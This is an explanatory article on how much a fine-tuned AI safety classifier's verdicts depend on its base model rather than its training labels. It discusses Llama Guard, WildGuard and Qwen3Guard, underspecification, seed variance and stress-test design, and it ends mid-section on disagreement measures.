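# How much of a fine-tuned safety classifier's judgment comes from its base model rather than its labels

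## What a safety classifier gets from its base model and what it gets from its labels

A safety classifier is a program that classifies messages to a chatbot, or the chatbot's replies, as harmful or harmless. Companies use these classifiers to filter messages and replies in their chat systems, and researchers use them to measure how often a model gives harmful answers. Most current classifiers are themselves language models. To make one, a developer takes an existing language model, called the base model, and trains it further on examples labeled harmful or harmless. The result is called a guard model, guardrail or safety judge.

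A classifier's decisions therefore depend on both its labels and its base model. The labels mostly determine its decisions on text similar to the training examples. On other kinds of text, classifiers trained on the same labels but built on different base models may disagree about what to flag. Anyone who has to vouch for a classifier needs to know how much the base model affects its decisions, because new labels can correct errors caused by wrong labels but may not remove a bias that came from the base model.

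### From base model to judge

In the first stage, pretraining, engineers train a neural network on an enormous amount of text, adjusting its weights (the millions or billions of numbers inside it) so that it gets better at predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Nobody has to label any of the text as harmful. But the text contains many discussions of crime, medicine, sex and insults, and to predict it well, the network has to learn which topics go together and what people tend to say about them.

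Most publicly used models then go through instruction tuning, which is further training on requests paired with good answers. This turns a text predictor into an assistant and often teaches it to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning is the general term for continued training on a smaller, narrower dataset. A safety classifier is fine-tuned on labelled examples.

*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes how Meta built its first Llama Guard model by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B, which has seven billion weights. Meta's in-house red team, which attacks the company's systems to find their faults, labelled 13,997 prompts and responses. Fine-tuning used three quarters of these and took 500 steps, or about one pass through the data.

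That small amount of fine-tuning changed the model's behaviour a good deal. When Inan and colleagues asked the untuned Llama 2 for verdicts on ToxicChat, a public set of real chatbot conversations, it returned only malformed text, so they scored it at zero. Llama Guard scored 0.626 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Llama 2 had not learned to answer in the required format, so its zero doesn't show how much it already represented about harm. The researchers also warned that Llama Guard's common-sense knowledge is limited by its training data and, "importantly", by its pretraining data.

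### How a judge scores an input

Inside the network an input x becomes a long list of numbers, h(x), which summarises what the model has computed about the text by its last layer. One way to get a verdict is to put a new output layer on top:

s(x) = sigmoid(w·h(x) + b)

Here w is a list of weights, one for each number in h(x). The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. The constant b shifts the total, and sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts it into a score between 0 and 1. Totals of −2, 0 and 2 give scores of 0.12, 0.5 and 0.88.

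The other way is to let the model write its verdict. Llama Guard's first word is either "safe" or "unsafe", and Inan and colleagues read the score off the probability of that word. IBM's *Granite Guardian* (2024) does the same with "Yes" and "No". The practice is still current: *Latent Safety Probes* (2026) scores guard models by the probability they give to the "unsafe" token. If only the relative probability of the two words counts, the score is

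s(x) = P(unsafe) / (P(unsafe) + P(safe))

This ratio has the same form as the first formula. A language model typically computes a raw score for each word as the dot product of h(x) with that word's vector, so the ratio equals the sigmoid of (v_unsafe − v_safe)·h(x), with v_unsafe − v_safe in place of w. The two designs differ in where w comes from. A new output layer usually starts from random numbers, but with written verdicts, pretraining has already supplied the vectors for "safe" and "unsafe", along with whatever the model learned about how people use those words. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes both designs within one family of judges, a generative version that writes its verdict and a streaming version with an added classification layer.

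The last step is to apply a threshold, say 0.5, above which the judge flags the text. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful text but also raises more false alarms. An auditor who compares two judges should set both thresholds by the same rule. Otherwise, a difference in thresholds will look like a difference in what the judges have learned.

Testers evaluate a classifier's verdicts by comparing them with trusted labels. For example, if 200 of 1,000 test items are harmful and the classifier flags 190 items, 150 of them correctly, it has missed 50 harmful items and raised 40 false alarms.

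| Measure | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | share of all verdicts that are right | 910/1,000 = 91% |
| Precision | share of flagged items that are harmful | 150/190 = 79% |
| Recall | share of harmful items that the judge flags | 150/200 = 75% |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 0.77 |

Accuracy can mislead when harmful items are rare. A judge that passes everything would be 80% accurate on this test but catch no harmful items, a recall of zero, so most work on safety judges reports F1. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports a precision of 0.947, a recall of 0.931 and an F1 of 0.939 for Llama Guard 3 on English responses.

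### A borderline case

In one exchange from BeaverTails, a public safety dataset, a user asks how much a cartel's drug mule makes, and the reply says $2,000 to $10,000 a trip. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) lists this exchange among the items on which language models acting as annotators disagreed. Annotators sometimes disagree because the policy is unclear, because they hold different values, or because some of them mark a safe reply as unsafe when the question was bad.

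Suppose a judge is given this exchange after training on a dataset with nothing like it. The harmful examples explain how to smuggle or make drugs, and the harmless ones are about nurses' pay, train times and recipes. At least two rules fit every label, so the labels can't distinguish between them. A topic rule would flag anything about drug crime, and a help rule would flag anything that would help someone commit a crime. The exchange is unsafe under the topic rule but probably safe under the help rule, since a pay range is of little use to a smuggler.

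A toy version of the scoring formula shows where the verdict comes from. In this version, h(x) has only two numbers, one for the drug-crime topic and one for practical help, and both are zero for every harmless example. Training keeps b fixed at −2, starts w at zero, and continues until the harmful examples score 0.88.

- Base model A represents the topic strongly and the help weakly, so a harmful example is (3, 1). Training raises each weight in proportion to the number it multiplies, and stops at w = (1.2, 0.4). The drug-mule exchange, with the topic but no help, is (3, 0). Its total is 3.6 − 2 = 1.6 and its score is 0.83: unsafe.
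- Base model B has the strengths the other way round, so a harmful example is (1, 3) and training stops at w = (0.4, 1.2). The exchange is now (1, 0), its total is 0.4 − 2 = −1.6 and its score is 0.17: safe.

The two judges were trained on the same labels, and they give each training example the same score, either 0.88 or 0.12. But they give opposite verdicts on the exchange.

A real h(x) has hundreds or thousands of entries, and fine-tuning usually changes h as well as w, so nobody can work out a real judge's verdict by hand like this. But the effect does appear in real models. *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) reports a similar experiment with grammar in place of harm. The training sentences fit two rules equally well, one linguistic and one superficial. The rules gave different answers on the test sentences, which showed which one the classifier had adopted. RoBERTa, an older language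 model, favored linguistic rules only after a lot of pretraining, and the ambiguous labels could not have taught it that preference.

There is no reason to expect pretraining to fill the gap left by the labels to the same extent in every classifier. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026) studies diagonal linear networks, which are simple enough to analyse exactly. It shows that the result of fine-tuning can depend on pretraining or be independent of it, depending on factors such as the scale of the starting weights. The more new features the network learns during fine-tuning, the less the result tends to depend on pretraining, although an intermediate regime has some of both. Diagonal linear networks are much simpler than a judge with eight billion weights, so the paper gives a reason to measure the effect of pretraining on such a judge but does not estimate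 its size.

The base model, the mix of labels, and chance all affect the judgments that the labels leave open. Chance includes the order of the examples and the starting values of any new layer. As for the mix, according to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, doubling the ratio of safe to unsafe training examples from an even split moved some borderline test items from unsafe to safe.

### Why accuracy cannot answer the question

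The obvious test is to build judges on several base models and compare their scores. Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) did this in *WILDGUARD* while developing WildGuard, a judge from the Allen Institute for AI. The scores differed little, which they took as a sign that their training data mattered most. That is a sensible reading for choosing a base model, but similar scores do not establish that the judges gave the same verdicts.

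Take two judges with error rates e1 and e2 on the same items. With only two possible verdicts, they disagree exactly where one is right and the other is wrong. If they are both wrong on a share o of the items, then

disagreement = (e1 − o) + (e2 − o) = e1 + e2 − 2o

The overlap o can be as large as the smaller error rate, in which case the disagreement is |e1 − e2|. If e1 and e2 sum to at most 1, the overlap can also be zero, and the disagreement is then e1 + e2.

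Two judges that are each 90% accurate on the same 1,000 items make 100 errors each. They disagree on no items if they make the same errors, and on 200 if they have no errors in common. If their errors are independent, they share about 10 and disagree on about 180 items. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) derives the same limits, expressed as agreement rather than disagreement, to compare image classifiers with people.

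Precision, recall and F1 do not measure how often two judges agree. Two judges could both have exactly the figures in the table above and disagree on anywhere from 0 to 180 items.

In *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019) constructed a problem with 100 data points on which four simple classifiers tie for the best possible accuracy, 75%. Any two of them differ on 50 points, which reaches the upper limit of e1 + e2. On real data about criminal reoffending, they found a model only 1% less accurate than the best one, yet the two models' predictions conflicted for over 17% of the people. They deliberately searched for linear models that disagreed, so the 17% figure shows what is possible rather than typical.

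Two classifiers that are each 99% accurate can disagree on at most 20 items in 1,000, but this limit holds only for the kind of item used to measure their accuracy. Error rates may be much higher, and are often unknown, on off-distribution inputs, which differ in kind from the training and validation data. Researchers call a training procedure underspecified when it can produce many models that score the same on the held-out test but behave differently on other inputs.

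Safety classifiers in actual use can also flag similar shares of answers but disagree about which ones to flag. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), a test of chatbots that look up documents before they answer, found that Llama Guard flagged 14% of answers, ShieldGemma 17% and WildGuard 20%. Their agreement was only 0.47 to 0.66 as measured by kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level). These figures imply that any two of the classifiers disagreed on roughly 10% to 16% of the answers. The three have different base models and different training labels, so the results cannot show how much each difference contributes to the disagreement.

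### What "how much comes from the base" can mean

A single verdict can't be divided into a part from the base model and a part from the labels, because the labels act only by changing the base model's weights, and the base model gives no usable verdicts without some training or instruction. Developers can still measure the base model's effect by comparing classifiers trained from different base models on the same labels. Let J(B, L, r) be the classifier that results from base model B, label set L and random seed r. The effect of the base model is then the share of inputs on which J(B1, L, r) and J(B2, L, r) give different verdicts. Developers need to compare this share with the share of verdicts that change when only r changes, since a classifier whose verdicts vary with the seed will also seem to depend on the base model.

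The result applies to the base models, label sets and inputs that were compared, and changing any of these can change it. In the drug-mule case, the classifier built on base model A answered unsafe and the one built on B answered safe. If enough examples about criminals' earnings were added to the training data, all labeled harmless, both classifiers should answer safe, and the choice between A and B would no longer affect the verdict. The result also depends on which base models are compared. Two sizes of Qwen3 have more in common than a Qwen model and a Llama model, so a small effect between the Qwen3 sizes doesn't imply a small effect between Qwen and Llama.

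*TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) scored 18 judges on prompts, final responses and reasoning traces, the working that some models write out before they answer. WildGuard and a judge listed as GPTSafeGuard had similar F1 scores on prompts, 86.4% and 87.0%, but scored 59.6% and 79.6% on reasoning traces. A comparison on prompts alone would have missed this 20-point gap, though the two judges differ in more than their base model.

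An auditor also has to decide what counts as the base model. WildGuard starts from Mistral 7B, while Qwen3Guard starts from instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3, and any refusals a model learned during instruction tuning already reflect someone's view of harm. Earlier safety training can strongly affect later fine-tuning. When Inan and colleagues fine-tuned both Llama Guard and plain Llama 2 on ToxicChat, Llama Guard needed only 20% of the training data to match Llama 2 trained on all of it. Llama Guard's earlier labels, on roughly 10,500 training examples, count as part of the base model if the auditor treats Llama Guard as the base, but as labels if the auditor treats Llama 2 as the base.

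Many safety classifiers also take a policy as input, which is a list of forbidden categories placed in the prompt with the text. Changing the policy changes the results even when the weights stay the same. On OpenAI's moderation test set, Llama Guard's area under the precision–recall curve, which summarizes performance across all thresholds, was 0.837 with its own categories, 0.847 with OpenAI's categories and 0.872 with descriptions and a few examples added. Meta trained for this sensitivity by removing the violated categories from the policy in some training examples and changing the label to "safe", so the same conversation could have either label. The policy text is best treated as a separate factor and held constant when comparing base models.

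The labels also need tracing, because a model may have written them. Rao and colleagues used GPT-4 to label and filter much of WildGuard's training data, then had people check 500 items. GPT-4 agreed with the human majority on 92% of prompts, but on only 82% of judgments about whether a response was harmful. Where they disagreed, WildGuard was trained on GPT-4's judgment. Agreement among people was also only moderate, with a kappa among three annotators of 0.55 for harmful prompts and 0.50 for harmful responses on WildGuard's test set.

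The influence of the base model is harder to separate from that of the labels in Qwen3Guard, because Qwen models also helped produce the labels. Several Qwen models voted on the labels for its unlabelled data, and another, Qwen3-32B, served as the teacher when the team cleaned the dataset. An auditor could replace the Qwen base model with a Llama one, keep the labels, and see little change, but the new classifier might still have learned Qwen's leanings from the labels. Pooling labels from several unrelated models reduces this problem but does not remove it.

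### Llama Guard 4, a judge of mixed ancestry

Llama Guard 4, which Meta released in April 2025, has all of these complications. NVIDIA's *Llama-Guard-4-12B Overview*, which reproduces much of Meta's model card (the information sheet that developers publish with a model), describes how Meta built it. Meta started with the pretrained Llama 4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model. Each mixture-of-experts layer in Scout has one shared block that processes every token and sixteen others that a router switches between. Meta removed the router and those sixteen blocks, kept the shared block, and did no further pretraining. It then fine-tuned the remaining 12 billion weights on a mix of data from two Llama Guard 3 models and new multilingual and multi-image examples.

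The base model is therefore a part of Scout that never ran on its own during pretraining. A test that used all of Scout as the base would measure a different model.

NVIDIA gives the labelling method as "Human", but that must be incomplete. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that the data for Llama Guard 3 started from the original Llama Guard set, with its red-team labels. Meta then added responses generated by a language model and used Llama 3 to label them. Llama 3 also helped people clean the collected samples. For user prompts, the team found human labels slightly better, especially in borderline cases, where an auditor most needs to know whose judgment the label records. A classifier built on Llama 4 was therefore very probably trained on some of Llama 3's labels.

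Meta cautions in the model card that Llama Guard 4's performance, including on judgments that need common sense, "might be limited by its (pre-)training data". That phrase covers both the base model's pretraining data and the classifier's own training data, and the published scores do not separate their effects. On Meta's own English test, Llama Guard 4 has an F1 of 61%, 8 points above Llama Guard 3. On the final responses in TRACE, which are in English and Chinese, Wu and colleagues found that it scored lower than Llama Guard 3, at 62.9% against 66.0%. Meta changed both the base model and the training data between the two versions. Separating the effects of these changes would take at least one more classifier, such as the cut-down Scout trained only on Llama Guard 3's data, or Llama 3 8B trained on the text portion of Llama Guard 4's data.

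## Testing whether equally accurate models agree on unfamiliar inputs

Before comparing base models, an auditor should find out how often the labels fail to determine the classifier's verdict. The simplest way is to train the classifier several times with the same base model and labels, then check whether the resulting classifiers agree on inputs unlike the training data. If they disagree on an input, the labels did not determine the verdict.

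*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a general procedure for detecting underspecification, in which the same training can produce many models that score about equally on held-out data but have learned different rules.

One of their examples uses a standard epidemic model rather than a neural network. The model has two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the number of days D that a person stays infectious. Early in an outbreak, infections grow exponentially at a rate of β − 1/D, so early case counts reveal that difference but not β or D separately. For example, β = 1.3 with D = 1 and β = 0.4 with D = 10 both give a growth rate of 0.3 a day, so they fit the early data equally well. But the first pair predicts that about 3% of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second predicts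 about 40%. More early case counts would not show which pair is right, but a study of how long patients stay infectious would.

### The procedure

The test has four steps:

1. Retrain the model several times, changing only something that should not matter, usually the random seed.
2. Confirm that the copies score about the same on held-out data.
3. Run all the copies on stress tests, which are test sets built to show how a model behaves on one chosen kind of input.
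4. Compare the spread of results on the stress tests with the spread on held-out data.

The second step is needed because even held-out scores can depend on the seed. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) found this on several standard language tasks. Some safety classifiers vary less. When Wu and colleagues retrained a detector with three seeds on top of one fixed representation, the standard deviation of its F1 on WildGuard data was only about 0.004.

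A stress test can compare scores across subgroups of an ordinary test set, such as requests on different topics. It can use inputs from a new source, such as reasoning traces for a judge trained on prompts. Or it can change one thing about an input and check whether the verdict changes when it should.

Most models do worse on a stress test than on ordinary data, so the evidence for underspecification is a difference in how the copies get worse, not a low score. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The ink did predict cancer in the training images, so any copy that did well on them would have used it, and all the copies would fail together on unmarked skin. Retraining would not produce a better copy. If the copies' scores vary widely, some of them learned a better rule from the same data, and the data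 did not favor that rule over the worse ones.

The researchers then check any spread they find among the copies in three ways. They compare its size with the spread on held-out data, or with the gap between different kinds of model. They test whether held-out scores predict the spread, because if they do, the copies were not equally good to begin with. They also look for a consistent pattern in how the copies differ, since random errors alone would produce some spread.

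Models with similar accuracy can still disagree on many inputs, so an auditor who looks only at accuracy may think them nearly interchangeable. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned 30 copies of an image classifier from one pretrained model and tested them on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of everyday objects in unusual settings and positions. Accuracy was 52.0%, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, but two copies disagreed on an average of 25.3% of the photographs. On ordinary photographs of the same kinds of object, they disagreed on 9.4%. Part of the difference arises because models that make more errors have more opportunities to disagree.

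### One hundred copies of BERT

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) gave the clearest demonstration of such a spread in a language model a year earlier, in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. They fine-tuned BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, 100 times to decide whether one sentence follows from another, a task called natural language inference. The training data, MNLI, contains pairs of sentences labelled as entailment (the second follows from the first), contradiction or neutral. The runs differed only in the starting weights of the new output layer and the order of the training examples.

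On held-out MNLI data, all 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On average, two copies gave the same answer on 93.1% of examples. If their errors had been independent, they would have disagreed on more than a quarter of the examples, so they mostly made the same mistakes. All 100 copies got the same 6,526 of the 9,815 examples right and the same 526 wrong. Some of those 526 probably have incorrect labels.

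McCoy and colleagues then used HANS, which tests for shortcuts that work well on MNLI. One shortcut is to assume that the second sentence follows from the first if all of its words appear there. This gives the wrong answer for "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor". The table shows the copies' accuracy on five kinds of sentence pair for which the shortcut fails. Guessing would score 50%.

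| Kind of sentence pair | Lowest | Highest | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| First sentence contains a prepositional phrase | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| First sentence contains a relative clause | 9% | 67% | 33% |
| First sentence joins two nouns with "and" | 12% | 72% | 45% |
| First sentence is passive | 0% | 4% | 1% |

Accuracy on sentences with swapped subjects and objects ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%, a spread about 55 times as wide as on MNLI. But every copy failed on nearly all the passive sentences, so retraining BERT another hundred times would probably not have produced a copy that handled them.

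The copies' accuracy varied widely only on certain kinds of sentence. HANS has 30 categories, and the shortcuts give the right answer in 15 of them. The copies' mean accuracy was at least 96% in 14 of those and 83% in the other. In the 15 categories where the shortcuts fail, the copies all did poorly in some and varied widely in others. A single overall stress-test score is therefore not enough for an auditor, because an average over many categories can look stable even when the verdicts in one of them depend almost entirely on the seed.

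### Groups of runs with different strategies

The scores of the 100 copies could simply be scattered along a continuous scale. But Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, found that the same 100 copies fall into two groups. Their method blends the weights of two copies, θA and θB:

θ(α) = αθA + (1 − α)θB

As α goes from 0 to 1, the blend changes from copy B into copy A. The researchers measured each blend's error on ordinary MNLI data. If the error stays low throughout, the two copies are probably similar solutions, but if it rises in the middle, a barrier separates them. The researchers grouped the copies by the height of these barriers and found one large group and a smaller one with 12 members.

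The small group behaved as if word order didn't matter. Its mean accuracy was 9.6% on the HANS examples where word overlap misleads, compared with 30.1% for the large group. The large group was more sensitive to grammar but used a different shortcut, treating a sentence as implying any complete clause inside it. The two groups had almost the same accuracy on MNLI itself, at 83.9% and 84.4%.

That half-point gap could mean that the small group is just slightly worse at everything. Juneja and colleagues argue against this for MNLI, where the stress test separated the groups more cleanly than the held-out score did. Also, copies that avoided the clause shortcut tended to do worse on MNLI, which would be odd if the groups differed only in general quality. Their evidence is weaker on a second task, recognizing duplicate questions. The held-out score separated those groups better than the stress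 test did, so overall quality may explain much of the difference.

Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, tested where in the network the copies diverge. They took the ten best and ten worst copies on the word-overlap examples, joined the early layers of one to the later layers of another, and measured the combined model's accuracy on MNLI. Joins in the first three quarters of the network barely reduced accuracy, even between a good copy and a bad one. Later joins between good and bad copies reduced it a lot, but later joins within either group of ten still had almost no effect. This suggests that the copies differ mainly near the end of the network. The method can detect the difference without a stress test, but the researchers had already used one to choose the best and worst copies, and they did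 not try to sort the other 80.

Groups like these affect how many runs an auditor needs. If 12% of runs fall into a minority group, the chance of seeing none of them is 53% with five runs, 28% with ten, and just under 8% with 20.

### What runs from one base model cannot show

All of McCoy's copies started from the same BERT weights, so the base model cannot explain why some did better than others, and the experiment is not evidence of a base-model effect of any size. It shows how much of the copies' behavior the labels did not determine, and that chance determined some of it.

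Agreement between the copies would not rule out such an effect either. In the drug-mule example, every retrained copy of a judge built on base model A would flag the exchange, and every copy of a judge built on B would pass it. The copies of each judge would agree with one another, even though the verdict depends entirely on the base model. The uniform failure on passive sentences could likewise come from the MNLI labels, from something BERT learned in pretraining, or from both.

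The base model may influence how widely its fine-tuned copies vary as well as how well they do on average. Juneja and colleagues repeated their analysis with RoBERTa, which has the same architecture as BERT but was pretrained for longer with somewhat different settings. The fine-tuned copies of RoBERTa did much better on the word-overlap examples and did not form clear groups.

McCoy and colleagues suspected that their copies would have varied even more if they had also repeated BERT's pretraining. To test the effect of pretraining, D'Amour and colleagues pretrained a larger version of BERT, with 340 million weights, five times on the same text with different seeds. They then fine-tuned each model 20 times per task, which gave 100 copies for each task.

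In one task the model scored how similar two sentences are, and in another it worked out which person a pronoun refers to. The copies performed similarly on ordinary data. Their similarity scores had a correlation of 0.87 to 0.90 with human ratings, and their pronoun accuracy was 96.0% to 96.5%. The stress tests measured reliance on gender stereotypes. For the similarity task, the researchers checked whether the model rated a sentence about a profession, such as "a doctor is walking", as more similar to the same sentence about a man or about a woman. They then correlated the difference between the two scores, across professions, with the share of women in each profession in the United States. A correlation of zero would mean that the model's associations did not follow the employment figures.

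The correlations ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 on the similarity task and from 0.26 to 0.51 on the pronoun task. Earlier work found a range about as wide as the pronoun one, 0.31 to 0.55, across different types of pronoun system. Scores on the ordinary tests barely predicted the correlations, so a developer could not have picked the less stereotyped copies by choosing the most accurate ones.

Copies from the same pretraining run tended to cluster, especially on the pronoun task. The researchers measured this with an F statistic, which compares the variation between pretraining runs with the variation within them and would be about 1 if the pretraining seed made no difference. It was 9.7 for the similarity task and 7.9 for the pronoun task. With 20 copies per run, these values imply that the pretraining seed accounted for roughly 30% of the variance on the similarity task and 26% on the pronoun task.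 F grows with the number of copies per run, so the values don't mean that pretraining mattered eight or ten times as much as fine-tuning.

The results for natural language inference were similar. Accuracy on MNLI stayed between 83.4% and 84.4%, while the pretraining seed affected scores on HANS (F = 5.0) and, more strongly, on tests that added a meaningless negated phrase to the sentences (F = 18 to 20). Even before fine-tuning, the five models' overall scores on StereoSet, a test of stereotyped word choices, varied by 3.35 points. That was more than the gap between the top six models on the public leaderboard, even though those models differed in size, architecture and training data.

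Changing the pretraining seed is about the smallest possible change to a base model, so these results probably understate the effect of switching model families. They also concern gender and grammar rather than harm. Verdicts about harm may or may not be as sensitive, depending on the labels and the inputs, and an auditor would need stress tests for harm to find out.

### Building a stress test for harm

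A good starting point is two rules that both fit the training labels, like the topic rule and the help rule in the drug-mule example. To separate them, a test needs harmless items about drug crime, such as questions about sentencing or smugglers' pay, and harmful items about something else, such as requests for help with insurance fraud. Each item should be paired with a very similar one that has the opposite label, so that a judge can't do well by flagging everything or nothing.

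Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) built *HATECHECK*, a test of this kind for hate speech classifiers. To decide what to test, they reviewed earlier research and interviewed 21 people at 16 organizations that work on online hate. This produced 59 candidate behaviors, and they kept 29. Eighteen are forms of hate, such as threats, slurs and hateful questions. The other 11 are harmless contrasts, such as quoting a hateful remark to condemn it, or saying that nobody in a group deserves to die.

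The team wrote 3,901 short test cases, most of them from templates with a gap for the name of a group, so that each of seven groups appeared equally often. Five trained annotators labelled every case, and their agreement was very high (kappa = 0.93). For 22 cases, fewer than four annotators agreed with the intended label. The team removed those and every other case from the same templates, which left 3,728.

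They then tested two BERT classifiers, one trained on about 25,000 labelled tweets and the other on about 100,000 tweets labelled by a different team. The classifiers had F1 scores of 70.8% and 70.3% on their own held-out data. On sentences that negate a hateful statement, such as "No Muslim deserves to die", the classifiers were right only 12.8% and 12.0% of the time.

The two BERT models, trained on different sets of labels, may have failed in the same way because both sets of tweets contain too few negated examples to teach the distinction, rather than because of BERT itself. Röttger and colleagues expected that training on more such examples would help. Perspective, Google's commercial classifier, did even worse, at 3.8%. The two BERT models may also have disagreed more than their similar scores suggest. They got about 17 and 16 of the 133 cases right, so their verdicts could have differed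 on as few as one case or as many as 33.

The two models clearly differed on other tests. For neutral statements that merely mention a group, one was right 20.6% of the time and the other 58.7%, so they disagreed on at least 38% of the cases. On sentences about disabled people, the scores were 71.0% and 37.1%. Because both models started from BERT, Röttger and colleagues took such differences as a sign of how much the training data matters. They are probably right, but there was only one model for each dataset, so the random seed could explain part of the difference.

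The results also show why harmless test items need harmful counterparts. SiftNinja, another commercial classifier, had by far the best score on negated hate, getting 96.2% right. But it seldom flagged anything, and it caught only 9.0% of the hateful cases in the whole test.

HateCheck covers single English sentences, whereas most current safety judges also have to assess chatbots' replies. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges the Judges?*, built a Chinese test of judges that assess replies. They divided a written safety policy into 269 specific risks and wrote each one as a question and as a statement, giving 538 basic requests. They then varied these requests in 21 ways, changing features such as framing, format or language while keeping the meaning. Nine of the variations suited only statements, so there were 9 × 269 + 12 × 538 = 8,877 varied requests. Four chatbots answered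 every basic and varied request, and seven safety judges assessed all 37,660 replies.

This design lets an auditor trace a failure to one part of the policy and one kind of variation. The researchers grouped the results into seven risk categories, which gave 49 combinations of judge and category. In 45 of them, the judge's verdicts differed from the reference labels more often on replies to varied requests. The judges caught between 23% and 64% of the unsafe replies to these requests.

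However, conflict can rise even when the judges are just as reliable, because they miss unsafe replies more often than they wrongly flag safe ones, and the chatbots gave unsafe replies to about 2% of the basic requests and 20% of the varied ones. On the varied requests, WildGuard caught 23.1% of unsafe replies and wrongly flagged 3.1% of safe ones. If both rates had been the same on the basic requests, its conflict rate would still have risen from about 4.5% to 18%. Reporting missed unsafe replies and false alarms separately avoids this problem. An auditor can also test how a variation affects the judge by keeping the reply fixed and changing only the request.

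The seven judges differ in both their base models and their labels, so the results do not show which caused the disagreement. An auditor could reuse the design by running the same requests and replies through several judges that have different base models but were trained on the same labels.

### How stress tests can mislead

A stress test usually needs correct answers, but borderline content may not have any. Yang's team took its reference labels from several language models and had experts check a sample. The team labelled 465 replies "disputed" and left them out of the accuracy figures. Of these, 365 came from two of the 21 kinds of variation, so the exclusion affects some parts of the test much more than others.

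Even a firm label can depend on one policy. In one of the team's examples, a chatbot translates a French sentence that praises smoking and dismisses its dangers. The reference label is "unsafe" because the policy treats a faithful translation of harmful content as harmful. One judge gave the same label, and another labeled the reply safe, which would be correct under a policy that treats translation as neutral. Strong models also interpret the same written rules differently. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), three strong models assessed whether replies complied with OpenAI's published specification, and their verdicts agreed only moderately.

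Röttger's team removed every ambiguous case, which makes the accuracy figures easier to trust, but those are the cases where the base model is most likely to change the verdict. It would be better to keep them in a separate set and measure only how often the judges disagree, which doesn't require knowing the correct answers.

Templates cause a different problem. *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets* (2020) points out that stress tests often contain many nearly identical examples, so a model tends to get them all right or all wrong together. This exaggerates the spread between runs. Suppose a test has n items, each copy gets an item right with probability p, and results on any two items have a correlation of ρ across copies. The variance of the copies' accuracy is then

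p(1 − p)/n × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

With 1,000 unrelated items and p = 0.5, the standard deviation is 1.6 percentage points. If the correlation between items, ρ, is only 0.1, it is 16 points, close to the 17 points that McCoy's team found on swapped subjects and objects. A spread this large reflects real differences in the rules the copies learned. But it may come from one decision repeated a thousand times, so it is weak evidence of how often verdicts would differ on varied real messages. It is safer to use many templates and to treat each one as a single item when estimating uncertainty. Röttger's team varied the vocabulary and grammar of its cases for this reason, though 460 templates still produced 3,495 of the original 3,901 cases.

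Some tests measure a judge's ability to read the text more than its standard for what is harmful. When the HateCheck cases had spaces between the letters, the two BERT models caught only 43.9% and 37.6% of the hateful ones, although they caught about 90% of plainly spelled statements of hatred. This was probably because they failed to recognize the words, not because they had become more tolerant. D'Amour and colleagues found a related pattern in their inference tests. The copies' accuracy on misspelled sentences had a correlation of 0.40 to 0.43 with their ordinary accuracy, compared with 0.07 for HANS, so the misspelling test partly measures general skill.

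When an auditor compares base models, the stronger one will often decode disguised text better. The classifier trained from it would then give different verdicts from the other classifier, even if both base models had the same concept of harm. The auditor can guard against this by including obviously harmful and obviously harmless content in each unusual format, and excluding any format in which either classifier cannot tell them apart.

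## Counting the harm verdicts that change with the random seed

An auditor has to measure the effect of the random seed before attributing disagreement between safety judges to their base models. Suppose a judge built on a Llama model and another built on a Qwen model are trained on the same labels and disagree on 10% of messages. If two judges built on the same Llama model with different fine-tuning seeds disagree on 9% of messages, switching to Qwen made almost no difference. If they disagree on 1%, most of the 10% comes from the base models.

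Seed noise can hide a small effect without hiding a large one. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) shows this in chat models rather than judges. The researchers fine-tuned each base model five times on each dataset, changing only the seed, and scored how harmful the resulting models' answers were. In the most extreme case, a small Llama model's score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 across seeds. Fine-tuning raised harmfulness substantially in every case, so that conclusion holds. But with one run per model, nobody could have told whether a gap of 0.05 between two such models came from the seed alone.

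### Three measures on a small example

The table shows invented verdicts from five judges that differ only in their fine-tuning seed. U means unsafe and S means safe.

| Input | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct label | U | U | U | U | U | S | S | S | S | S |
| Judge 1 | U | U | U | U | S | U | S | S | S | S |
| Judge 2 | U | U | U | U | S | U | S | S | S | S |
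| Judge 3 | U | U | U | U | S | S | U | S | S | S |
| Judge 4 | U | U | U | S | U | U | S | S | S | S |
| Judge 5 | U | U | S | U | U | U | S | S | S | S |

Every judge misses one harmful input and wrongly flags one harmless input, so all five have an accuracy of 80% and an F1 of 0.80.

The disagreement rate is the share of inputs on which two judges give different verdicts. It is 0% for judges 1 and 2, and 40% for judges 3 and 4, which differ on inputs 4, 5, 6 and 7. The average over all ten pairs is 22%.

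Ambiguity is the share of inputs on which at least two of the equally good judges differ. Here that happens on inputs 3 to 7, so ambiguity is 50%.

The formula for kappa is

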